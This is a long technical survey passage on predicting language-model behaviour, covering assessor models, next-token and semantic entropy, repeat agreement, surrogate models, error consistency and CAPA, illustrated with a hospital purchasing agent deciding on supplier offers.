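In an experiment that the paper reports, human ratings of a question's difficulty predicted well whether language models would answer it correctly, but people didn't make good use of difficulty when they tried to spot the models' errors. The paper also describes a study by Dreyfuss and Raux, which found that people judge a chatbot as they would judge a person. They distrust it after one mistake on an easy question and trust it too much after one success on a hard one. People's forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time, while a calibrated predictor scored 0.15.

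*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a questionnaire to measure how well users feel they can predict a system, starting from interviews with 20 crowdworkers. A user could score high on it and still predict the system no better than chance.

The target's own confidence did better on the data-conversion task, scoring between 0.096 and 0.122 across the four GPT-3 models, against 0.125 to 0.144 for the external predictor. Both methods beat the baseline of forecasting each model's average success rate, which would have scored roughly 0.21 to 0.25. These are old models, though, and the paper reports that later training on human preferences made language models' confidence less well calibrated.

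The paper raises other objections to relying on a model's estimates of its own performance. Getting these estimates requires running the model, so they save no computation on tasks it will fail. They usually cover correctness but not safety or other indicators. Training a model to forecast its own success also gives it two goals that can conflict, since it could become better at forecasting but worse at the tasks.

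For these reasons the authors prefer external models, especially assessors, which learn from records of a target's successes and failures. Burnell and colleagues tested several on the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents search for rewards in a simulated arena. Predicting the overall success rate for every agent and task gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate improved the score to 0.176, and adding task features, such as the size and distance of the reward, improved it to 0.148. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore came from knowing which agent was competing, and only the rest came from the task features, although the agenda focuses mainly on forecasts for individual tasks.

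### A measure relative to the predictor

Q depends on both the target and a family of predictors, so a new method or a bigger budget can lower it even if the target stays the same. The authors intend this, and point out that some phenomena look unpredictable until somebody finds the pattern.

Q is hard to use because nobody can try every predictor in a large family. In practice, researchers train a few and report the best score, which is only an upper limit on Q. If all of those predictors do badly on car E, the pattern may be too complex for them or there may be no pattern. For a language model, repeated runs can help distinguish these cases by showing how much of the loss is noise. Comparing two targets also requires using the same family, budget, score and kind of task for both.

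The choice of family can also affect liability. The paper proposes that harm should count as predictable if any "available and conceivable diligent method" could have foreseen it, whether or not the designers used that method. A manufacturer would prefer a narrower family, under which fewer harms would count as predictable.

Researchers can also make a system look predictable by trying different features and indicators until some combination works. The paper acknowledges this risk but doesn't say how to guard against it.

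### Forecasting whether an output is good

The predictable AI agenda gives two main reasons for forecasting validity instead of behavior. The first is that behavior is more affected by randomness. A car's exact movements depend on other drivers and on chance, while whether it arrives safely is much less sensitive to those details. The second is that users often want output they couldn't have predicted.

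These are good reasons for a user deciding whether to rely on a system, but they don't help someone who needs to know what it will choose. If an agent has two options and the predictor knows which is correct, a forecast of whether the agent will be correct is also a forecast of its choice. For an offer that meets the instructions, a 95% chance of a correct decision is a 95% chance of acceptance. But the supplier can't make this conversion because it doesn't know the hospital's price ceiling. With more than two options, even a confident forecast of failure doesn't identify which wrong option the agent will pick.

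It can also be easier to predict what a system will do than whether its output will be valid. The paper's example is a language model that sends each consumer complaint to one of five departments and always picks the fourth.

The predictability figures in this example are wrong. The paper defines predictability here as the best predictor's chance of correctly anticipating success or failure, and gives 0.70 for the constant router, which is right 15% of the time, and 0.20 for one that picks at random. A predictor that always forecasts failure would score 0.85 on the constant router and 0.80 on the random one. The conclusion that randomness makes a system harder to forecast still holds, because no predictor can exceed 0.80 on the random router, while one that understands the complaints can exceed 0.85 on the constant one.

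V in the formula could also stand for "the agent accepts". Q would then measure how hard the choice is to forecast. However, the predictor would need records of past choices, and the program's benchmarks instead record whether answers were correct. The simplified formula also assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes, and the paper leaves "causal loops involving predictions" as an open question. Newcomb's problem has such a loop because the forecast sets part of the payoff. Philosophers also disagree about which choice is correct in that problem, so "validity" has no agreed meaning there.

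*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world that fits the data from the settings it knows, exactly or approximately. Many such models can fit the same data but lead to different choices in a new setting. The agent is "weakly predictable" there if an observer can rule out at least one option because some alternative looks better under every model that fits. Ruling out an option is much weaker than forecasting what the agent will do, but it applies to settings where nobody has yet observed the agent.

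### What the program has produced

The main results of 2025 and 2026 are tools for forecasting whether models will succeed. Pacchiardi and colleagues released their benchmark, which scores targets and predictors in pairs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, which rates how much of each ability a task demands and uses the ratings to forecast success. AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* cites the study as published in *Nature* in 2026.

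Most uptake so far has come from collaborators. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* describes a community that the Cambridge centre started with Microsoft Research and Princeton, and Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents the method as joint work with Princeton and Valencia. *Scales++* (2025) instead uses sixteen of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions so that evaluations cost less. OpenAI has funded Hernández-Orallo's research through a grant to a Cambridge program on predictable AI.

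The more ambitious part of the agenda, building systems that are easier to predict, still consists mostly of proposals. One is to penalize a model more in training for errors on easy tasks than on hard ones, so that it fails where people expect it to. Another is to teach models to decline tasks beyond their ability. The paper also cites evidence that neural networks become simpler when they learn to predict their own internal states, and suggests that this could make them more predictable.

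*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of ADeLe's secondary authors, discusses extending the scales beyond abilities to propensities, or what a model tends to do, which would bring the program closer to forecasting choices. The author hopes it will help test whether models are aligned and under control, and admits to being somewhat biased in the method's favor.

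## Entropy and repeat agreement of a model's own outputs

Anyone who can run a target model can measure how much its outputs vary, usually by their entropy or by how often repeated runs agree. Neither measure requires a trained predictor or a list of correct answers. However, researchers developed most of these methods to detect false answers, and a method that does this well can still be misleading about what the target will do.

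### Next-token entropy

At each step the target assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. The entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has probability 1, and ln n when n tokens are equally likely. A step that gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 and "decline" 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61 nats. Raising e to that power gives 1.8, roughly the effective number of options. Perplexity, which Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, list among the measures of uncertainty, applies the same conversion to the average log loss over a text.

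A reply has many steps, so researchers have to combine their entropies. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) averages them, separately for the chain of thought and the answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) includes a baseline that takes the maximum over a span of text. The two methods give very different results for the purchasing agent's twelve-token form, where only the decision is uncertain. If the decision is a coin flip, the maximum is 0.69 nats but the average is 0.06.

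### Sequence entropy and length

The probability of a whole reply s is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Sequence entropy applies the entropy formula to whole replies:

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

Entropy is a sum over every possible string. There are too many strings to list, so researchers sample replies and average −ln p(s). Huang and colleagues write the formula for a single generated sentence, which gives an estimate from one sample.

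Longer replies tend to have higher sequence entropy because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole. If every token has a probability of 0.8, −ln p(s) is 8.9 for a 40-token email and 17.9 for an 80-token one. Length normalization divides this by the number of tokens, which gives 0.22 for both. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that normalizing assumes uncertainty doesn't depend on length, and that it has worked in experiments but has little theoretical justification.

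Total and per-token entropy both include uncertainty about wording, but the supplier wants to know how predictable the decision is. Suppose each token in the 40-token email that accepts gloves at $60 a case is a choice between two wordings with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The email then has a sequence entropy of 20 nats, or 0.50 per token. The twelve-token form has 0.69 nats, or 0.06 per token. By both measures the email is much less predictable than the form, even though the decision in the email is certain and the one on the form is equally likely to go either way.

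### Entropy over meanings

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to remove the variation in wording. The method has four steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question from the target.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that one can't be true without the other. The question counts as context: "Paris" alone isn't a statement, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". A small classifier or a prompted language model makes these judgments.
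3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Take the entropy of the group probabilities.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France ten times, with "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. Without access to token probabilities, the simplest approach is to group the answers by meaning and treat each group's share of the samples as its probability, which here gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, called the entropy computed this way discrete semantic entropy and found that it performs about as well as the full version, which uses token probabilities.

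| | As strings | As meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Entropy | 1.28 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Chance that two runs match | 30% | 82% |
| Best possible hit rate | 40% | 90% |

The chance of a match is the sum of the squared shares, so for meanings it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

These figures treat the ten samples as the model's true distribution. Small samples make a model look more consistent than it is, as they do for the noise floor. If the model really gives some form of "Paris" 90% of the time, the estimated semantic entropy averages 0.27 over many sets of ten, and about a third of the sets contain no other answer, so their estimate is zero. Comparing only distinct pairs of samples corrects the match rate, giving 22% for strings and 80% for meanings.

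The published estimators also differ. The formula printed in the 2023 paper averages −ln p over the distinct groups, so a group of one answer counts as much as a group of nine. On the Paris sample it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, argue that the 2023 estimator is unsound because it requires sampling meanings directly, but a model only produces strings. They estimate each group's probability first and weight the groups by it, which worked better in their tests. Farquhar and colleagues also weight the groups. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the weighted entropy by ln k, where k is the number of samples, to make results comparable across sample sizes. On that scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the Paris answers score 0.14.

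### Repeat agreement and the best hit rate

Semantic entropy is the noise floor on the log score for a predictor that forecasts the meaning of the answer. The rate at which two runs disagree determines the noise floor on the Brier score for a yes/no forecast. That floor is 0.09 for a forecast of whether the model will name Paris.

Repeat agreement also limits the best possible hit rate. If two runs agree with probability A, the most common answer has probability between A and √A. At 82% agreement, a predictor that always names the most common answer is right between 82% and 91% of the time. At 30% agreement, the range is 30% to 55%.

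Huang and colleagues describe two simpler measures. Repetition is the share of samples identical to the temperature-0 answer, which is 0.4 in the example if that answer is "Paris". Diversity is one minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples, which gives 0.6. (Despite its name, diversity rises as answers become more alike, and the survey prints the fraction upside down.)

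How often runs agree depends on what counts as a match. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 three times on 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 requirements, and even then the tests could differ. One run would therefore be a good guide to GPT-5's overall success rate but not to the individual tests it writes.

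### Semantic entropy as an error detector

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could flag wrong answers. They sampled ten answers per question from OPT, a family of open models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets: TriviaQA, which tests recall of trivia, and CoQA, which asks about a supplied passage.

With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA for separating wrong answers from correct ones. This beat sequence entropy, with or without length normalization, and asking the model whether its answer was true. Counting the distinct meanings scored 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA. On average, the model gave answers with 3.9 distinct meanings to trivia questions it got wrong and 1.9 to those it got right.

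The 2024 *Nature* study tested six newer models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. The models answered without supporting passages, because they made too few mistakes to study when given them. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalized sequence entropy, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. These models are now old, and the study found signs that asking the model works better as models get larger.

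Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the correct protein mutation, KRAS G12C, in some runs and G12D in others. The researchers say the method doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently.

Consistent errors are common enough to matter for error detection. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that models tend to repeat confidently. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, so the models' answers rarely varied in either case. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives with the same meaning in all fifteen samples.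 According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.46 for these errors and 0.88 for others. The AUROC for self-consistent errors can't exceed 0.5 when the same samples and grouping determine both the label and the score, because these errors then have zero entropy and no correct answer can have less.

### Grouping errors and sampling costs

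The model that groups the answers also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Grouping the four wordings in the Paris sample takes at least three comparisons. At 92.7% accuracy, all three are right about 80% of the time if mistakes are independent. A single mistake can change semantic entropy a great deal. It rises from 0.33 to 0.80 if the grouping model wrongly separates "The capital is Paris" from the other two forms, and falls to zero if the model puts "Lyon" with "Paris".

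Requiring entailment in both directions tends to split answers that most people would treat as the same. In the 2024 study, a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in the others. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives other examples, including two statements that mitochondria supply energy to cells, which failed the test because one added "in the body".

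A grouping model's judgments can also be inconsistent. It may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The standard algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each group, so the resulting groups can then depend on the order of the answers. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) instead puts answers in one group if any chain of matches connects them. This removes the dependence on order, but a long chain can join answers with quite different meanings.

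Sampling usually takes more computation than grouping. Generating ten answers takes ten times the computation of generating one, while grouping them takes at most 45 comparisons by a classifier much smaller than the target. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough, but Aichberger and colleagues argue that small samples give imprecise estimates because ordinary sampling finds an alternative meaning only by chance. Their method identifies the words that matter most to the meaning, such as "Einstein" in "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", and replaces them with likely alternatives. It then reweights the new answers to correct for the deliberate search. To avoid repeated sampling, some researchers train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate semantic entropy from a single pass.

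### Degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, while later methods allow degrees of similarity. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that strict grouping separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their method builds a matrix of similarities between the answers, scales it so that the diagonal sums to 1, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two equally common answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 if the answers are unrelated (s = 0), 0.33 if s is 0.8, and zero if they have the same meaning (s = 1). They also prove that, for any grouping, some matrix of this kind has an entropy equal to the semantic entropy.

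The researchers compared the methods on 60 combinations of model and dataset. On the two largest models, Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct, the best version of kernel language entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for semantic entropy. Asking Llama 2 70B Chat whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.77, also higher than semantic entropy, whereas semantic entropy ranked higher on average in the *Nature* paper. The two studies used different models to group and grade the answers, which may explain some of the difference between detectors.

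Grewal and colleagues compare answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each answer's meaning, instead of entailment. They define uncertainty as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. On questions from Google searches, with the best cutoff for each method, theirs classified 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers as reliable, compared with 65% for semantic entropy. But it also classified 26% of the wrong answers as reliable, compared with 17% for semantic entropy, so part of the gain came from accepting more answers overall.

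Leniency is a bigger problem when the goal is to forecast a model's choices. "We accept your offer of 500 cases" and "We decline your offer of 500 cases" are about the same subject and differ by one word, so an embedding may well place them close together. But they are opposite outcomes for the supplier, and if an agent sends each half the time, its choice is as unpredictable as a coin flip.

### Reasoning models and long outputs

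With reasoning models, researchers have to decide whether to compare chains of thought or only final answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) samples several chains for each question and groups only the final answers. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) criticizes this kind of measure for discarding the structure of the reasoning behind each answer. That criticism is fair when the goal is to check the reasoning, but a supplier who wants to know whether the agent will accept doesn't need to know whether two acceptances followed the same argument.

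*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that high token entropy in a model's reasoning can mean either productive exploration or confusion, and low entropy can mean either justified confidence or early commitment to a wrong path. The paper looks at how entropy changes from step to step instead of relying on its level.

Reasoning also seems to make models' errors more consistent, and therefore harder to detect by resampling, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. This is a problem for the hospital, which wants to catch bad decisions, but it helps a predictor that can run a copy of the agent, because a mistake the agent makes every time is easy to forecast.

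Long texts are harder to compare because two biographies of the same person can agree on some facts and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly, but it required 18 new answers per claim.

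*AGSC* (2026), a method for long texts, groups sentences by theme and becomes unstable when the boundaries between themes are unclear. *Lost in Stories* (2026) uses token entropy to look for contradictions in long generated stories. In two Qwen models, the passages with errors had an average entropy of about 1.28, compared with 1.14 and 1.07 for the whole text. The paper recommends a check whenever entropy passes a threshold, but with averages this close, the threshold could also trigger checks on many passages without errors.

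### What entropy leaves open

Entropy limits how well a predictor can do without knowing the random seed, which determines the sampler's draws, but an actual predictor may not be able to reach that limit. Suppose the hospital runs its agent at temperature 0, with software that removes the remaining randomness, so that its decision on every offer has an entropy of zero. The agent accepts half of all offers between $95 and $100 a case, and its choice depends on small details of wording that nobody has identified. Someone with a copy of the agent and its full prompt can forecast each decision perfectly with one run. For a supplier without a copy, the best forecast is 0.5 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

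A reply with high entropy can still have properties that are almost certain. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model to estimate the entropy per token of several kinds of text, and modern poetry had the highest. If someone asks a model for a fourteen-line poem about the sea, ten samples will probably differ so much that each forms its own group, which gives the highest possible semantic entropy for ten samples, ln 10 or 2.30 nats. But the poem will almost certainly mention water. High entropy is also not necessarily a fault. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses semantic entropy to score creativity, where varied answers are the goal.

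For forecasting, the groups should match the outcomes that the predictor cares about. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) comes close to this. It uses a language model to label each generated story by genre, location, main character's name and five other features, then averages the entropies of the eight features. A predictor would want to keep the entropies separate, since a model could vary the genre freely and still give every main character the same name. For the purchasing agent, the right groups are accept and decline. Grouping by entailment would separate a plain acceptance from one that also confirms the delivery date, which would add uncertainty irrelevant to the decision.

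The best sampling temperature also differs between detecting errors and forecasting an agent's choices. Kuhn and colleagues detected errors best at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced the variety of the samples against their accuracy. A forecaster has to sample at whatever temperature the agent uses.

*CoE* (2026), a study of systems that combine several models, notes that two models can each have low entropy and still give different answers. A supplier that tests its offer on a different model from the hospital's could therefore get ten acceptances in ten runs and then be refused by the hospital's model.

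## Agreement between models and the use of stand-ins

An outsider who can't run a copy of the target can run a different model, called a surrogate, and take its answer as the forecast. Using a surrogate requires no training and no records of the target's past behavior. The supplier could paste a draft offer into any commercial model, add a guess at the hospital's instructions, and see whether the model accepts.

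The raw agreement rate is the share of prompts on which two models give the same answer. It is also the hit rate of a predictor that always forecasts the surrogate's answer. But a high rate doesn't show that the models are alike. Suppose the purchasing agent and the surrogate each make the right decision on 90% of offers, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 81% of offers and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% merely because both are good at the task.

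Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. If c_obs is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their task accuracies, then

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the agent and the surrogate agree on 90% of offers, k is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Out of 100 offers, both are right on 85, both are wrong on 5, and each alone is wrong on another 5. The surrogate predicts five of the agent's ten mistakes, where an unrelated model would predict one. Someone who knew the hospital's instructions and always forecast the correct decision would also have a hit rate of 90%, but would predict none of the mistakes.

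Two models can reach a k of 1 only if they are equally accurate. A surrogate that is right on 60% of offers can agree with this agent on at most 70%, which limits k to 0.29.

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee similar mistakes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with people on recognizing objects from silhouettes. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four matched people's error patterns as closely as people matched one another's.

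### Counting the same mistake

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) identifies two flaws in error consistency. The metric counts any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that fail the same half of a multiple-choice test get a perfect score even if they never pick the same wrong option. It also ignores probabilities, so two models that give "accept" probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreeing, while two that give it 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreeing.

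They require a measure to adjust for accuracy, distinguish different mistakes and use the models' probabilities. Their own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula for k but redefines its two inputs:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models give to option o, a₁ and a₂ are now the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The first line is the chance that one sampled answer from each model will match. The second line is the same chance for two unrelated models that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 60% of the time, the second line equals 0.52 with two options and 0.38 with ten. CAPA lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that the models agree no more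 than their accuracies imply.

An exact copy of the target can have a CAPA of zero with it. Suppose the target makes the right decision with probability 0.7 on every offer. A run of the target then matches a run of the copy with probability 0.58, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance. Because the target's mistakes are random, the copy's mistakes coincide with them only by chance. A low CAPA can therefore come from noise as well as from a real difference between the models, so anyone with access to the target should first measure CAPA between separate runs of it.

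The supplier can't calculate CAPA or error consistency because it doesn't know which decisions are correct. It can use Cohen's kappa, an older measure with the same formula that bases chance agreement on how often each model gives each answer. If the agent and the surrogate each accept 90% of offers, chance agreement is again 82%. Goel and colleagues reject this approach for multiple-choice tests because option A means something different in each question. Their objection doesn't apply to the purchasing agent, since "accept" always means the same thing.

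Using a language model in place of a missing answer key can bias the result. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of others without a key, and the judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

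### How alike models' mistakes are

More accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues took 130 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open models and sorted them into five groups by accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured each model's average CAPA with models in the same group from other developers, and found that it rose strongly with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

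*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. The paper applies it to the Hugging Face leaderboard and to Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that focuses on larger developers.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
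| Same answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same, if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Same answer on all questions, typical pair from different developers | 48% | 69% |

The last row comes from the study's regressions and is roughly the hit rate of a surrogate chosen without much care. More accurate models agree more often. On Helm, the regression implies agreement of about 86% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

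Some questions have a tempting wrong option that many models choose, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Shared mistakes are therefore weaker evidence that the models work in similar ways. They are just as useful to a predictor, though, whether they arise because the wrong option is tempting or because the models descend from the same model.

Results on Helm suggest that a strong model from another company is often a better surrogate than a weak sibling, meaning a model from the same developer or built on the same architecture. On Helm, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by 2.2 percentage points, while agreement rose by about 14 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, compared with 6.6 for a shared developer and 7.6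 for a shared architecture. Helm is probably the better guide for a supplier choosing among commercial models, because the Hugging Face list includes many variants that individuals made from the same base models.

The trend that alarms Goel and colleagues therefore helps prediction. They worry that models with shared blind spots won't catch each other's mistakes, but a surrogate that shares the target's blind spots can forecast those mistakes. The benefit is limited because the rates of matching errors in the table apply only when both models are wrong. If the surrogate also errs on 70% of the questions the target gets wrong, and picks the same option on 60% of those questions, it forecasts 42% of the target's wrong answers. A surrogate much more accurate than the target forecasts fewer, because it gets more of those questions right.

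Some pairs are far more alike than these averages suggest. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Testing a pair is therefore safer than relying on developers' names to judge whether the models are closely related.

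Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to purchasing decisions than multiple-choice tests are, since its only answer key is human judgment. Twenty models rated the fit between resumes and job descriptions on 1,800 pairs, and the researchers rated 450 of them themselves. For a typical pair of models, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. In a simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews, and about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but rejection by one model was still good evidence of rejection by the others.

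### Surrogate fidelity

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ask when measurements on an open model support claims about a closed one. They tested eleven models from four families (Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini), ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.1. They left out Claude and GPT-5 because the developers don't release those models' token probabilities.

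Their main test uses 3,270 true/false questions, each about a short passage. For each question, they calculated the log-odds, ln(P(true)/P(false)), from the probabilities of the model's first token. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the log-odds moved, which shows how much the answer depended on that sentence. For the five smaller open models, they also recorded what happened inside the model. They compared models by r², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for.

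The original abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* names three levels of comparison: output, behavioral and representational. The revised paper calls them prediction, attribution and mechanistic.

| Level | What the researchers compared | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Log-odds on each question | 0.72 |
| Behavioral | Change in log-odds after deleting a sentence | 0.45 |
| Representational | Size of the change in internal activations | 0.84 |
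| Representational | Direction of that change relative to the answer | 0.20 |
| Representational | Attention, the weights with which a model draws on each part of the prompt | 0.90 |

Agreement was higher at the output level than at the behavioral level in 360 of 385 comparisons across all the benchmarks. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, median agreement at the behavioral level fell to 0.17. Two models can therefore give the same answers but rely on different parts of the prompt. According to the original abstract, agreement in predictions "substantially overstates" agreement in behavior.

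The revised paper qualifies this conclusion because two models can have a high r² just from both being able to do the task. Models that can do it give high log-odds to true statements and low ones to false statements. The questions therefore form two clusters, and the gap between them produces a high r² even if the models agree on little else. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 overall but 0.42 among true statements and 0.35 among false ones. Across all pairs, splitting the questions this way reduced the output level to 0.50 and 0.41, close to the behavioral level of 0.43 in both groups. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the output level was about 0.2 and the behavioral level was more than 0.5. Chlenski and colleagues present this last comparison only as a diagnostic, since it selects cases where the models already agree.

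So the high figure for output mostly measures agreement on the right answer. It is a weaker measure of whether the two models are unsure in the same cases, which a supplier needs to know about a borderline offer.

The behavioral level matters to a supplier who can change the offer. Suppose the agent and the surrogate both reject an offer of $101 a case with delivery in "about two weeks". If the surrogate rejects it mainly because of the price and the agent mainly because of the vague date, cutting the price to $97 will change only the surrogate's answer.

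Models also agree little on how new instructions change their answers. On 400 questions from another benchmark, the researchers replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives. The mean r² between models' log-odds rose from 0.39 to 0.48, but the mean r² between the shifts that the new prompts caused was only 0.09. A surrogate is therefore a weak guide to how the agent would respond if the hospital rewrote its instructions.

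Attention patterns were nearly the same across models, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in how another responded to deletions. A shared architecture or matching attention is therefore poor evidence that a surrogate will react as the target does, and it does not replace testing outputs.

Being from the same family didn't guarantee a match either. Llama 3.3-70B predicted GPT-4o's log-odds slightly better than GPT-4.1 did (0.85 against 0.84).

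How heavily the surrogate relies on a single sentence can help indicate when to trust it. The study used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen itself relied heavily on one sentence, it picked the right one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% by chance. On the rest, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help distinguish the two groups.

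### Where a surrogate is good enough

A surrogate works best when the predictor has the full prompt, both models are good at the task and the case is clear. Any capable model that has read the hospital's instructions will probably accept an offer at $60 a case with next-week delivery. A supplier with 10,000 such offers can screen them cheaply with a small model, though the supplier gains little over someone who just applies the instructions.

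Without the instructions, even the hospital's own model can be a poor stand-in. Borderline offers are also hard to predict, because small differences between models decide the outcome and the target may be partly random. Reasoning models add more uncertainty. Chlenski and colleagues read probabilities from a single step, without letting the models reason first. Goel and colleagues tested only multiple choice because they found no reliable way to compare free text.

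A surrogate that ranks offers perfectly can still get many decisions wrong, and r² doesn't detect this because it ignores any constant difference between two models. If the surrogate accepts up to $105 a case and the agent up to $100, the surrogate is wrong about every offer in between. Its stated probabilities can be even further off. Log-odds in the study went beyond 30 for GPT-4.1 but stayed below 10 for Llama 3-8B. A surrogate that is wrong at log-odds of 30 gets a log score of 30 on that forecast, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast.

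The supplier can correct both problems if it has some of the agent's past decisions. It can run the surrogate on the same offers, find the price at which the surrogate's decisions diverge from the agent's, and adjust the forecasts. It should also check that the surrogate predicts the agent's decisions more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

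## Assessor models that forecast success and failure

An assessor learns from records of the target's successes and failures, then estimates the probability that the target will succeed on a new task. Unlike a surrogate, it doesn't attempt the task itself. For the hospital, an assessor could be a small program that reads each supplier's offer and gives, say, a 93% chance that the purchasing agent will decide correctly.

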